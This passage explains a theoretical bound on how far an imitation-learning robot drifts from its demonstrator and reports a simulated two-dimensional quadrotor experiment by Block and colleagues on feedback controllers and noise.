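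The probability that the robot is more than a distance ε from the demonstrator at a given time is at most a constant times

Hε + (1/ε²) × (total W1 error in the copied actions),

where H is the number of decisions, and each action is a whole sequence of controllers. A small ε makes the first term small and the second large. With the best choice of ε, the bound is proportional to the cube root of the total error, so halving it takes an eightfold reduction in that error. The result compares the robot's and the demonstrator's distributions at each time separately, and a guarantee for whole trajectories needs stronger conditions.

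Block and colleagues tested the method on a simulated quadrotor drone that moves in two dimensions. With feedback controllers and strong noise, a policy trained on one demonstration outperformed a policy trained on ten demonstrations without controllers or noise, although the first policy's results varied widely between training runs. Without the feedback controllers, adding noise quickly worsened performance.
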